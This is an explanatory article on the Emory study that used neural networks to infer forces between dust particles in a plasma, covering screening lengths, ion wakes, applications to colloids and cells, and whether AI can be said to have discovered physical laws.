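The table uses the screened Coulomb formula to show how much these lengths change the force. The force at 0.5 millimeters is set to 100 in every row.

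| Screening length | Force at 0.5 mm | Force at 0.75 mm | Force at 1.0 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 mm | 100 | 31 | 12 |
| 0.48 mm | 100 | 33 | 13 |
| 1.2 mm | 100 | 41 | 21 |
| No screening | 100 | 44 | 25 |

Almost tripling the screening length makes the force at 1.0 millimeters 1.8 times as strong. An effect this large should be visible in the curves, because the inferred forces in the group's simulation were within 10% of the true forces. The difference between 0.42 and 0.48 millimeters is too small to mean much by itself.

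Long screening lengths are also much less certain than short ones. If the ratio between the forces at 0.5 and 1.0 millimeters is wrong by 10%, a true length of 0.42 millimeters would be estimated as between 0.38 and 0.46, but a true length of 1.2 could be estimated as anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1. Yu and colleagues warn that their fits cannot accurately determine lengths above 1.2 millimeters, because the model can infer the forces only up to that distance. The evidence that the length increases with particle size is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases by a factor of three.

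An error in the screening length has little effect on the inferred charges. If the light pair's screening length were 1.2 millimeters instead of 0.42, a fit that gave the same force at a separation of 0.3 millimeters would lower each charge by about 7%. For spheres with a fourfold difference in mass, this would change the exponent relating charge to mass by about 0.05.

### How wakes could change the fitted length

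Yu and colleagues attribute the short lengths to the ion wakes, which also shortened the fitted lengths in the group's simulation. How much the wakes shorten the fitted length depends on their strength and extent, so wakes that differ between light and heavy spheres could make λ appear to depend on size.

The simple wake model shows why no single length fits well. Suppose the plasma's own screening length is 1.2 millimeters and each sphere has a wake 0.2 millimeters below it, with a charge 45% as large as the sphere's. The force between spheres at the same height then falls with distance as if λ were 0.54 millimeters at separations of 0.3 to 0.6 millimeters, and as if it were 0.97 millimeters at separations of 0.6 to 1.2 millimeters. A single λ fitted over the whole range can't match both parts, which leaves a systematic mismatch like the one the group reports.

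Wakes can produce the size dependence of λ only if they are stronger, relative to the sphere's charge, under light spheres than under heavy ones. A heavy sphere may well have a larger wake, but if its charge is larger by the same factor, the wake cancels the same share of the repulsion and λ stays the same.

The next table gives the wake charges that would make a single plasma screening length appear as fitted lengths of 0.42 millimeters for light spheres and 1.2 millimeters for heavy ones. The wakes are again 0.2 millimeters below the spheres, and the fitted curves match the forces at distances of 0.3 and 1.2 millimeters.

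| Plasma's own screening length | Wake under light spheres | Wake under heavy spheres |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mm | 86% of the sphere's charge | None |
| 2.0 mm | 89% of the sphere's charge | 32% of the sphere's charge |

These wakes under the light spheres are much stronger than physicists usually assume. The PNAS simulation used 50%, and Shu and colleagues used 30% or 40% in their 2026 study of melting clusters.

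In the measurements for light spheres at heights of 0.15 and 0.30 millimeters, each sphere repels the other at short range, and the upper one is pushed about twice as hard. A wake with 86% of the charge, 0.2 millimeters below its sphere, would instead make the upper sphere attract the lower one. If the same wake were 0.4 millimeters below, both spheres would repel and the ratio of the forces would be 1.9, close to the measured value. Strong wakes therefore fit the measurements only if they are also fairly far below the spheres.

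Another possible cause is the screening formula. It assumes that a sphere disturbs the surrounding particles only slightly, which is false close to a highly charged sphere. Carstensen explains that the formula overestimates how many ions gather there. Heavier spheres have more charge, so the formula fails over a larger region around them.

How much this matters depends on the ions' speed. Without screening, the voltage around a sphere with 30,000 electrons stays above 0.04 volts out to 1.1 millimeters, which is far enough to affect slow ions over most of the fitted range. Ions streaming with 0.5 electronvolts or more are strongly disturbed only within 0.1 millimeters of the sphere, so the effect on the fit would be negligible.

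### The reach of the force and the plasma's own screening

Emory News reports that the "drop off in force does depend on the particle size". This describes what the group measured, since in the learned curves the force weakens more slowly with distance between two heavy spheres than between two light ones. Someone simulating a mixture of sizes could use that result without knowing its cause.

The study does not show that the plasma's own screening length depends on the size of the spheres. The curves reflect the combined effect of the spheres and their wakes, so a plasma with a single screening length could produce them if the wakes varied with sphere size. The group's explanation is of this kind.

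If wakes only shorten the fitted length, the longest fitted value sets a lower limit on the plasma's own screening length. A fitted length of 1.2 millimeters for a pair of heavy particles would mean that the plasma's length is at least that long. This agrees with the estimate for electrons, but limits how much the ions can contribute to the screening.

### What the simulation rules out

The group simulated a plasma with a single screening length, and the fitted lengths for a pair of spheres of about 0.45 nanograms and a pair of about 1.44 nanograms differed by only 8%. Random tracking errors, the design of the networks and the fitting procedure are therefore unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

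But every simulated wake had a charge that was the same fraction of its sphere's charge and was the same distance below its sphere, so the simulation does not test the case where wakes are relatively stronger under light spheres. The group could test this by simulating a single plasma screening length with wakes that vary with sphere size, then checking whether the fitted lengths spread out as they do in the experiment.

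Height could also bias the network's results, because heavy spheres float lower. For the light pair, the fitted screening length increases with height and exceeds 1.2 millimeters above the sheath. If this trend is right and the network's estimate of the effect of size includes some of the effect of height, the lengths for the heavy spheres would be too short. The real dependence on size would then be even stronger than measured.

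Textbook theory predicts the opposite trend, with the screening length increasing as a sphere sinks, because the plasma becomes thinner and the ions move faster toward the electrode. If the real sheath behaves this way, mistaking an effect of height for an effect of size would make heavy spheres appear to have longer screening lengths even if size had no effect. The fits at a height of 0.03 millimeters are vulnerable to this error because both the lightest and the heaviest spheres seldom reached that height.

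The same problem affects experiments that use spheres of different sizes to probe the sheath. *Parameters of a collisional radio-frequency sheath and dust characteristics* describes one such experiment in argon at pressures of 30, 55 and 100 pascals. The researchers compared the heights at which spheres of different sizes floated and calculated how the screening length changed with height. If size also affects the effective screening length, this comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of height.

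### Earlier measurements

Physicists had good reasons to use the screened Coulomb formula in the sheath. Konopka's *Determination of the Interaction Potential of Microspheres in a Plasma* describes experiments in which micrometer-sized spheres collided in the sheath. The review *Complex (Dusty) Plasmas* compares the method to collision experiments in nuclear physics, because the researchers calculated the force from how the particles moved during a head-on collision.

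In 2000, Konopka's group reported that the horizontal force followed the screened Coulomb formula under several plasma conditions, with no sign of attraction within the accuracy of their measurements. The Emory physicists also found that spheres at the same height repel each other. Their curves are precise enough to show small departures from the formula, but these are consistent with the earlier finding that it is a good approximation.

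*Simple method to measure the interaction potential of dielectric grains* describes another experiment in which the formula fit well. The screening length fell as the gas pressure rose, which the researchers expected. This supports the textbook claim that the plasma affects the screening length, but does not test whether particle size also affects it.

Yu and colleagues cite the 2010 charge measurements by Carstensen and colleagues as earlier evidence that the length increases with size. The two methods in that study also gave screening lengths, in millimeters:

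| Method | Spheres 12 µm across | Spheres 20 µm across |
|---|---|---|
| Natural vibrations | 0.49 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.42 |
| Spinning gas | 0.68 ± 0.18 | 0.60 ± 0.16 |

In the vibration method, the researchers recorded each pair's random motion for 3,000 seconds and compared how fast the two spheres moved in unison with how fast they moved toward and away from each other. In the spinning method, they inferred the screening length from how the distance between the spheres grew with rotation speed. With strong screening, the repulsion falls off quickly, so the distance changes little until the rotation is almost fast enough to throw the spheres out of the trap.

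Only the vibration method gave a longer screening length for the larger spheres, and the increase was smaller than its uncertainty. The spinning method gave a slight decrease. The study therefore weakly supports a size dependence, although its uncertainties are too large to rule one out.

The two sizes also floated at different heights. Carstensen estimated the plasma density at each height from the spheres' vertical vibrations, then calculated the screening length that electrons and ions would produce there. It was 0.49 to 0.60 millimeters for the smaller spheres and 0.57 to 0.71 for the larger ones. The difference in height alone could account for an increase of about 17%. Ions did most of the screening in these estimates, whereas the Emory group left them out of its estimate of 1 to 2 millimeters.

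### Separating the wakes from the plasma

Carstensen's later experiments suggest a way to test the wake explanation. The thesis reports that a strong magnetic field parallel to the ion flow greatly weakens the wake forces, probably because it reduces the wake's positive charge. Carstensen's apparatus could reach about 4 tesla, compared with 0.04 tesla in the Emory experiments. If wakes cause the light pairs' short screening lengths, such a field should increase those lengths and reduce the difference between light and heavy pairs. The experimenters would also have to measure the plasma's density and temperature, because the field could change them.

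Researchers could also test the explanation without a new experiment by using the published data and code to refit the force curves. The new fit would use one screening length for the whole plasma at a given height, instead of separate lengths, and give each sphere a wake of adjustable strength. For 15 spheres with wakes at a common depth, this would require 17 adjustable values in place of the 15 screening lengths.

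The new fit could include spheres at different heights, where the unequal forces carry more information about the wakes. If the fit matched all the curves without a systematic mismatch, the data would not be evidence that the plasma's own screening length depends on particle size.

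## Applying the method to colloids, cells and other systems

In Emory News, Burton calls the framework "universal" and says it could apply to other many-body systems. The article's examples are clusters of living cells and colloids such as paint and ink, in which small particles float in a liquid. Yu and colleagues call the approach "widely applicable", including to things that propel themselves. In a 2023 conference abstract, Yu and Burton expected the model to suit other systems "where high-quality experimental data is available".

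The published networks describe spheres coasting through a thin gas, so most other systems would need a different equation of motion. Those systems would also have to meet five conditions, which researchers can check before training a network.

| Condition | How the dusty plasma meets it | Check for another system |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking never swaps two individuals | The laser makes 200 sweeps a second | Compare the distance an individual moves between images with the distance to its nearest neighbor |
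| A measurable label stands in for hidden differences | Average height ranks the spheres by mass | Calculate the label from each half of the recording and see whether the two agree |
| The motion covers the distances of interest | The magnet keeps nine or more spheres moving irregularly | Count how often pairs come within each range of distances |
| Forces act mostly in pairs | Pair forces are enough to fit the accelerations | See whether the force between two individuals changes when a third is nearby |
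| Each term in the equation has different inputs | Separation, position and velocity enter different terms | See whether one term's inputs can be calculated from another's |

*Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (2026) describes an algorithm that, like the Emory model, separates the forces between individuals from those of the surroundings, but uses sums of simple functions instead of neural networks. The algorithm first finds the smallest and largest separations, positions and velocities in the data, then fits the forces only within those ranges, a limit the Emory pair network doesn't have.

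### Colloids

A plastic sphere 1 micrometer across slows to about a third of its speed in water within 60 billionths of a second. The largest spheres in the Emory plasma take about a second. An ordinary camera cannot capture such a brief change, so researchers have to infer the forces on a colloidal particle from its velocity instead of its acceleration:

vᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ ρ̂ᵢⱼ + bᵢ + random motion

Here uᵢⱼ is the speed that neighbor *j*'s push gives particle *i*, which equals the force divided by *i*'s drag per unit of speed, and bᵢ is the velocity caused by the surroundings. The model no longer needs the drag network, because every other term now includes drag.

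This change also removes the Emory group's main check, which compared two estimates of each particle's mass, because mass does not appear in the equation. Researchers could compare drag instead. Water molecules jostle small particles more than large ones, and if the temperature is known, the size of this random motion gives a particle's drag. Ten thousand independent steps would determine the drag to within 1% or 2%, which is good enough for a size label. If two particles push each other equally hard, the ratio of the speeds they give each other should match the inverse ratio of their drags.

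The random motion also makes the forces harder to detect. If a neighbor pushes the 1-micrometer sphere with a force of 10 femtonewtons, the push moves the sphere about 0.01 micrometers in a hundredth of a second, while random motion typically moves it 0.09 micrometers. Even a model with exactly the right force would have an R² of only about 0.01. A low score would not mean that the model had failed, so researchers would need another test, such as simulating the particles with the learned forces and comparing their typical spacing with the experiment's.

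Measuring this push to within 10% takes about 76 seconds of observation with the two particles roughly the same distance apart. Filming faster would not shorten that time, because the random error in an average velocity depends on the total observation time. Researchers can combine data from many pairs to reach this total if the particles are identical, but not if every pair is different.

Measuring a colloidal sphere's velocity over a longer interval makes the push from a neighboring sphere easier to detect, but the sphere also wanders farther. In one second it moves by about its own diameter, so its distance from the neighbor may have changed completely. *Numerical methods for unraveling inter-particle potentials in colloidal suspensions* (2025) reports this effect in simulated particles that repel each other at short range. The researchers trained a network to match forces to velocities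 calculated from the distance moved between two images. The network predicted the force much better when the interval was short enough that the velocity was still closely related to the force at the start of the interval.

A moving particle also drags liquid along, and this flow moves its neighbors. The pair network could wrongly fit the effect of this flow as a direct force. One sign of this error would be that the inferred force between the same two particles changed when researchers added particles or moved the container's walls closer.

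### Particles that propel themselves

Some colloidal particles swim or roll by drawing energy from a chemical fuel or an electric field. *Learning general pair interactions between self-propelled particles* (2025) explains that the speed of a single such particle is usually easy to measure by averaging, but interactions involve too many variables for averaging to work. The effect of a neighbor can depend on which way each particle is facing, and the neighbor can turn a particle as well as push it. The Emory pair network does not take the direction a particle faces as an input, and it does not predict turning.

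*Emergent non-reciprocal pair interactions in catalytically propelled active polyhedra* (2026) adds these variables for many-sided particles propelled by chemical fuel. The researchers tracked each particle's position and heading and treated its neighbors' influence as an extra velocity. They represented this velocity with functions of distance and angle, and a short series of angular functions was enough for every particle shape.

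The experiment also met two of the conditions for a simple pair model. The particles were sparse enough that most encounters involved only two of them. The fuel also spread much faster than the particles moved, so the chemical pattern around each particle adjusted almost instantly, and the particle's influence depended on its current position rather than its past path. The researchers still had to choose the time between images carefully, because tracking becomes less accurate when the gap is too long.

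*Inferring interactions between active particles using harmonic traps* (2026) describes a way to collect data at chosen distances. Each particle sits in a trap that pulls it back like a spring, and a neighbor's push shifts its average position. The neighbor may also turn the particle, whose own propulsion then adds to the shift. The method infers the force and the turning effect separately, even if the camera records only positions. In tests, it accurately recovered known interactions, including a combination of chemical and screened electrical forces.

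### Moving cells

The model needs larger changes for cells, which propel themselves, so the force on a single cell depends on its velocity as well as its position. The environment network would need velocity as an input, and it could then reproduce the drag too. Researchers would have to merge it with the drag network, because they could not separate the two contributions using any recording.

Jouneau, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring three-body interactions in cell migration dynamics*, tested whether the forces between pairs of cells add up to the total force on each cell. They made patterns of three small square islands joined by narrow bridges and coated them with a protein that cells stick to. A microscope recorded three cells on each pattern for up to 48 hours as they moved between the islands. The team collected more than 1,500 hours of trajectories for each of two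 lines of human breast cells, one cancerous and one not. The islands were in a row, so a single number could describe each cell's position.

They used underdamped Langevin inference, the method for randomly moving particles that Brückner and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their equation gives a cell's acceleration as the sum of four parts: the cell's own motion on the pattern, the effects of each neighbor, a possible three-cell effect and random motion. The effect of a neighbor at distance d is

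f(d) × Δx + g(d) × Δv

where Δx is the difference in the two cells' positions and Δv the difference in their velocities. The first part attracts or repels. The second acts like friction that brings the cells' velocities closer together, or like the opposite of friction.

The noncancerous cells repelled each other at short range and had ordinary friction. The cancerous ones attracted each other at short range, repelled each other farther apart and had the opposite of friction. The Emory pair network cannot represent these velocity-dependent forces because its inputs do not include velocities. If researchers used it on these cells, the errors in its predicted accelerations would depend on how fast neighboring cells were moving relative to each other. Plotting the errors against a variable the model leaves out is a simple way to find this kind of failure.

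The pair effects were almost the same as those the group had found in experiments with only two cells, which is good evidence that they don't depend on a particular arrangement of three. The researchers found no three-cell effect in the noncancerous line. In the cancerous line, two cells close together repelled a third cell less strongly than the sum of their separate pushes.

That three-cell effect was statistically clear but made little difference to the motion. Jouneau and colleagues simulated the cancerous cells with and without it. Both simulations matched the experiment well, and including the effect did not significantly improve the match. They caution that effects among several cells could matter more in two or three dimensions, where each cell touches more neighbors.

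The analysis treats all cells of a line as identical, so the results describe an average cell. To distinguish between individual cells, as the Emory model does with particles, researchers would need a label for each cell, such as the size of its nucleus. A label averaged over the whole recording would hide any changes as a cell grows or prepares to divide.

For a similar problem in dusty plasma, studying how spheres gain and lose charge, Yu proposes switching the plasma on and off in a regular cycle and giving all three networks the current point in the cycle as an extra input. Because the cycle repeats, the recording would contain many examples of each stage, which would keep the networks from simply memorizing it. For cells, the extra input could be the stage between divisions, if the recording included enough cells at each stage. Yu also notes that most experiments on collective cell motion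 are still two-dimensional, although software for tracking cells in three dimensions exists.

### Embryos and animal groups

Living things can also push each other sideways. *Topological flowscape reveals state transitions in nonreciprocal living matter* (2025) describes mixtures of two types of starfish embryo. The researchers modeled each embryo's velocity as random motion plus two effects from every neighbor, one along the line between them and one at right angles to it. They fitted separate functions for each combination of types, so the effect of type 1 on type 2 could differ from the effect of type 2 on type 1. Because there were only two types, they could use the type itself as each embryo's label.

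The Emory model would need a second output from its pair network to represent the sideways effect. Without one, its errors would tend to point to the same side of the line between two neighbors.

Flocks can violate the pair assumption more seriously. A field study of starlings, cited in *Interpretable many-body interaction laws for collective motion from few trajectories* (2026), found that a bird's response to its neighbors depends on their order of closeness, not on their distance in meters. If a bird responds only to its nearest six or seven neighbors, another bird 2 meters away may affect it in a sparse flock but not in a dense one. A pair network that receives only the distance would learn an average of the two cases, and the apparent range of interaction would shrink as the flock became denser.

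Nonliving systems can have the same problem. Shu and colleagues give the example of small particles levitated by sound. Each particle scatters the waves that reach all the others, so the force between two particles depends on the arrangement of the whole group.

The claim that the framework is universal is still a prediction. The studies of cells, embryos and self-propelled particles used other inference methods, not the Emory networks, even though the Emory code is public. Burton's own group cited the learned forces in its 2026 study of melting clusters but did not retrain the networks. It analyzed the motion with simulations and a standard statistical method for finding patterns of joint movement. In 2025, Nemenman told Emory News about plans to teach students at the Konstanz School of Collective Behavior in Germany to apply AI to living systems.

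### Larger systems

Training time grows as the square of the number of particles, so training on an equally long recording of 2,000 spheres instead of 15 would take four to six years on the group's desktop computer. If each sphere interacted only with its nearest 14 or so neighbors, training would take 11 to 17 days, but the software would have to track which spheres were close enough to include.

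Memory would also be a problem. For every averaging window, the published code stores the position and label of every sphere at 15 moments, and repeats this list for each sphere on which it calculates the force. This comes to about 133 million numbers, or half a gigabyte, for 15 spheres, and would reach almost 10 terabytes for 2,000. Researchers could reduce both problems by training on fewer moments, since each image of a larger group contains more accelerations.

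Larger groups would also produce more mistaken identities, which Yu and colleagues consider the harder problem. If each sphere had an 8% chance of being swapped with another during a recording, about one trajectory would be wrong in a group of 15, which someone could correct by hand, compared with about 160 in a group of 2,000. One remedy would be to cut the trajectories at every close encounter and calculate a new average height for each piece. The spheres bob so fast that even a few seconds would give a fairly reliable average.

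The pair assumption may also fail in very large systems. Yu expects this with thousands of particles, because the dust would then hold a significant share of the plasma's charge, and each particle would affect the charge on the others. Density matters more than the number of particles. In the 15-sphere experiment, the number of electrons on the spheres is 2.5% to 7.5% of the number free in the region around them. That percentage would stay the same if the group grew to 2,000 spheres at the same spacing, but it would rise to between 25% and 75% if ten times as many spheres occupied the same space. Yu suggests graph neural networks for such systems.

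### The Genesis Mission award

Burton and Nemenman's July 2026 award comes from the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy (DOE) program for using AI in science. DOE set first-phase awards at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work. Successful teams can then compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years. According to DOE's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs 20260427* (2026), DOE usually makes a single award to the institution leading the team.

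The first phase pays teams to design and demonstrate a way to use AI in research, and to test whether it speeds up discovery or improves predictions. Teams also get access to the program's AI models and software.

Burton told Emory News that the team is "building on that work" from the dusty plasma study, but the new goal is different. Nemenman wants to find an equivalent of the ideal gas law for more complex systems. That law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules, whereas the PNAS method starts from the path of every particle.

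Cameras can still film the team's smallest target, a laboratory system of 2,000 particles, so a version of the PNAS method could work there if the tracking is good enough. Nobody can track individual particles in a supernova's shock wave, so studying one would require networks that work with averages such as density, temperature and flow speed. The team could still build known physics into the networks' structure, as it did for the dusty plasma, but it would need a new equation and new ways to check the results.

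## Judging whether AI discovered a physical law

The claim that AI discovered new physical laws comes from the July 2025 Emory News article, and Emory News repeated it in May 2026. In the paper, Yu and colleagues are more careful. They write that "compact and precise mathematical expressions" that would serve as physical laws for dust particles do not exist, and they do not propose any. Near the end, they call the ability to avoid biased assumptions "an essential first step in discovering new scientific laws".

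### The public claims and the paper

| Public claim | What the paper supports |
|---|---|
| AI discovered new physical laws | The group measured forces in five recordings but gives no new formula for them. |
| The study overturned accepted theories | Charge was not proportional to radius at higher pressure, but nearly was at the lowest. One screening length did not fit all pairs, which the group attributes to ion wakes. |
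| AI discovered non-reciprocal forces | The group confirmed earlier predictions of these forces and measured how they change with distance and height. |
| The method is "not a black box" | People can read the model's structure and plot what each network learned, but they cannot read the weights. |
| Experiments verified the findings | The experiments supplied the data. The checks were two estimates of each mass and a simulation. No separate experiment tested the charges or screening lengths. |

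Some of the exaggeration comes from the articles, not the physicists. Nemenman told Emory News only that some common assumptions about the forces are "not quite accurate", which is a fair description of the charge result. "Overturned" is too strong because the group tested the simplest form of the charging theory, which ignores collisions.

### Who did what

The physicists narrowed the problem before training the networks. They started from Newton's second law, split the force on each sphere into three terms, chose the inputs for each network, and used average height to tell the spheres apart. This work took more than a year of weekly meetings. Nemenman said it "turned out to be fairly simple" once they had found the right structure.

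The networks supplied three functions that nobody could have written down in advance: the force between two spheres, the shape of the trap, and the relationship between a sphere's average height and its drag. The force between spheres was the hardest because it depends on five quantities. The group could in principle have used another kind of adjustable function, but neural networks were a practical choice for so many inputs.

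The physicists themselves then picked a height and a range of distances, fitted the screened Coulomb formula to the learned curves, and compared the resulting charges with theory. The networks contain no charges or charging theory, so the conflict with that theory appeared only after the physicists had turned the curves into charges.

Particle physicists divide the work in a similar way. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes how machine learning helped in the search for the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Algorithms separated rare Higgs signals from common events that looked much like them. Without the algorithms, physicists would have needed 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity. But Malone writes that machine learning did not discover the Higgs boson by itself.

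The Emory networks had more freedom than those algorithms, which physicists had trained to recognize signatures predicted by theory. In some newer searches at CERN, physicists specify even less. An algorithm learns what ordinary collisions look like and flags unusual ones as candidates for new physics. In 2024, physicists on CERN's ATLAS detector reported that a search of this kind had found no significant deviation from the accepted theory.

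### Predicting, measuring and stating a law

Researchers can predict how a system moves without knowing the separate forces in it, and they can measure those forces without finding a general law.

The Emory group's networks predict the spheres' accelerations from their measured positions, with a typical error of 6% to 9%. This is prediction in a limited sense, because the accuracy score does not measure how well the networks would forecast whole paths.

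The group's main achievement was measuring the forces. For a given pair of spheres, the pair network gives a force at each distance and height. The measurement is reliable only where the spheres often met.

The group did not find a general law. A law should work in cases that people did not use to find it, but networks trained on one recording cannot describe the next, so the group had to train new ones for each recording. This is because the networks do not take gas pressure as an input, and their label for a sphere's size is its average height, which changes with the plasma. The same sphere could therefore have a different label in another recording.

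The closest thing to a law in the paper is the rule that charge grows as mass to the power *p*. The rule is compact, but the group fitted *p* separately for each recording, and the recordings cover only three pressures. They give no formula for calculating *p* in a new plasma.

The trend can be tested. A straight line between the exponents at the lowest and highest pressures gives an exponent of about 0.47 at 0.9 pascals. A 12.8-micrometer sphere would then have about 1.9 times the charge of an 8-micrometer one at the same height, compared with 1.6 times in the simplest theory. If new experiments kept confirming such predictions, the trend would start to look like a law, at least for this kind of plasma.

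The Emory exponent would not need an explanation to qualify as a physical law, but it lacks the generality of Johannes Kepler's rule relating the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun. Kepler published the rule in 1619, and it was useful before Isaac Newton explained it in 1687 because it worked for every known planet.

### Whether an unexplained result is a discovery

Scientists can also make a discovery without finding the law that explains it. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier showed that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity could explain. He suspected that an unseen planet was the cause, but no such planet turned out to exist. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity correctly explained the anomaly in 1915.

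The best case for the Emory study is that it found an anomaly of this kind. The networks were not required to match the theory of charging, and they produced curves that contradicted it. When the group simulated a plasma that obeyed the theory, the same procedure gave an exponent close to the correct one, so the method does not always produce a conflict. The physicists' expectations probably did not cause the result either, because they expected collisions to push the exponent below 1/3, and it rose above that value.

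The first argument against crediting AI with discovering a law is that the evidence for the anomaly is limited. Other astronomers confirmed Mercury's extra motion, whereas the evidence on charge comes from five recordings in one laboratory. The highest exponent comes from the run with the least vertical motion, where the networks had the least information for separating the effects of size and height. The results were also less new than the coverage suggests. Earlier experimenters had found charges that grew faster than radius, and Yu and colleagues cite an earlier report that screening length increases with particle size.

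The group has a plausible explanation for the unexpected screening length: ion wakes, which require no new physics. It has no explanation for the unexpected charge result and writes that the origin of the discrepancy "remains unclear". The charge result is therefore the better candidate for new physics, but it also most needs another experiment.

### How far people can see inside the model

Burton told Emory News that the method is not a black box because "we understand how and why it works". This is true of the model's structure, since each network represents one kind of force and outputs a physical quantity that people can plot.

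A physical law cannot be read directly from the pair network's 2,337 adjustable values, because none of them stands for a charge, a wake or a screening length. To find out what the network learned, physicists have to calculate its output for chosen inputs and interpret the resulting curves using theory they already know. This worked well for the non-reciprocal forces because theorists had described wakes decades earlier.

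It worked less well for the charges, but not because the network is hard to read. Even if physicists replaced the network with a short, exact formula that gave the same charges, they still would not know why a heavy sphere at 1.20 pascals carries so much charge.

### Recovering Newton's gravity from the planets

In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, planets and large moons, treating the masses as unknown. They then took a step that the Emory group did not and applied symbolic regression to the force the network had learned. In this method, an algorithm combines variables and simple operations into many candidate formulas and looks for a short one that fits well. It produced Newton's law of gravity, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance.

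These researchers also built in a good deal of physics. They assumed Newton's second and third laws and a force law that is the same everywhere and in every direction. The Emory group could not require equal and opposite forces between its spheres, because the plasma takes part in the interaction.

The planetary study produced a compact law that physicists had known for more than three centuries. This made it a good test of the method, since anyone could compare the answer with the correct one. The Emory study, by contrast, measured forces that were not known in advance, but it produced curves instead of a new formula.

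Symbolic regression on the Emory curves would be much harder. Astronomers know the positions of the planets very precisely, and one formula covers every pair. In the Emory group's simulation, the learned forces were within 10% of the true ones, so several formulas could fit them. One example is a screened Coulomb force with a screening length of 1.2 millimeters, about the longest in the study. Between 0.3 and 1.2 millimeters, a force that falls as distance to the power 2.2 stays within about 7% of it. An algorithm that favors short formulas might choose the power law, which would wrongly suggest that the plasma does not screen the spheres in the usual way.

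Pairs with short screening lengths would be easier to identify, because their forces fall too steeply at long range for a single power law to match. The formula would also have to describe spheres at different heights, which exert unequal forces on each other because of the wakes.

### Results that AI derived from theory

AI systems have also produced new formulas and proofs in physics by starting from existing theory. *GPT-5.2 cracks a theoretical physics puzzle that stumped scientists for years* describes one such result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. According to OpenAI, a version of its GPT-5.2 model worked on the problem for about 12 hours and produced a formula for an amplitude and a formal proof of it. The formula also satisfies a standard relation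 for building up amplitudes step by step.

This formula is a compact, general statement, which the Emory study lacks. But it follows from a theory physicists already accept, so it makes that theory easier to use without adding a new claim about how nature behaves.

OpenAI's October 2026 proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory is a much larger result of the same kind. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the original version of the theory in 1954 (4gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists use the quantum version to describe gluons, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's AI proved this for the pure theory, which contains the force carriers but no matter. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* announced that the physicist David Gross would lead a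 collaboration to interpret the work.

A computer can check every step of such a proof, but people still have to decide whether it proves the right thing. In early November, a committee of five experts was comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Its statement of November 25, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

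| Result | Starting point | Outcome | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory study | Recorded paths of 9 to 18 spheres | Force curves for those spheres | Repeat the experiment |
| Planetary study | 30 years of positions | Newton's law of gravity | Compare it with the known law |
| GPT-5.2 on gluons | An accepted theory | A formula and a proof | Check the proof and the standard relation |
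| OpenAI on Yang–Mills | Mathematical definitions | A proof that the theory is well defined | Check the proof by computer and the definitions by hand |

The next experiment could contradict the Emory force curves, and checking the analysis by computer cannot rule that out. No experiment can overturn a correct mathematical proof, but a proof about Yang–Mills theory cannot show how much charge a plastic sphere collects in argon. Finding that out requires an experiment or a theory of the plasma sheath good enough to replace one.

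The two kinds of work share one problem, which calls for people who know the subject. Douglas and colleagues write that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In the Emory study, calculating how well the networks fit the accelerations is easy, but it is much harder to decide whether a fitted screening length describes the plasma itself or the combined effect of the plasma and the wakes.

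### Nemenman's remark a year later

In the 2025 press article, Nemenman said there were "very few examples where something fundamentally new has been found directly" by AI. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) has since reported one in mathematics. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) says that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, and that a computer checked the proof's roughly 17 million lines of code.

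Calculation in theoretical physics has changed almost as quickly. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of less than $3 per correct answer. At first it seemed to have scored nearly 90%, but when the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the human solutions instead.

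These results have made the perspective article *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* out of date in calling AI's measurable impact "modest outside a few high-profile" areas, but they have not comparably changed what physicists know about nature. Huxiu reports that AI has made no generally recognized major discovery in physics so far, and that physicists see the Yang–Mills proof as confirming something they already assumed. Nemenman's remark therefore still holds fairly well for physics, especially for laws inferred from laboratory data.

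Kagan-Kans says the difference exists because physics depends on experiments in a way that mathematics does not. AI can do a day's calculation for a few dollars, but an experimenter still has to float the spheres and film them. Huxiu mentions a researcher who used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity that neither experiments nor computers can currently verify.

### The debate over results that nobody understands

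In 2026, physicists were also debating what to do with correct answers that people cannot follow. About two weeks after OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result, the Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026) wrote in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* that nobody could fully make sense of it. The expert committee has since accepted the result, but plans meetings to help the wider community understand it.

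Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins that includes the views of Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen. Krenn predicts that computers will soon solve physics problems in ways physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand. But Krenn also thinks new tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

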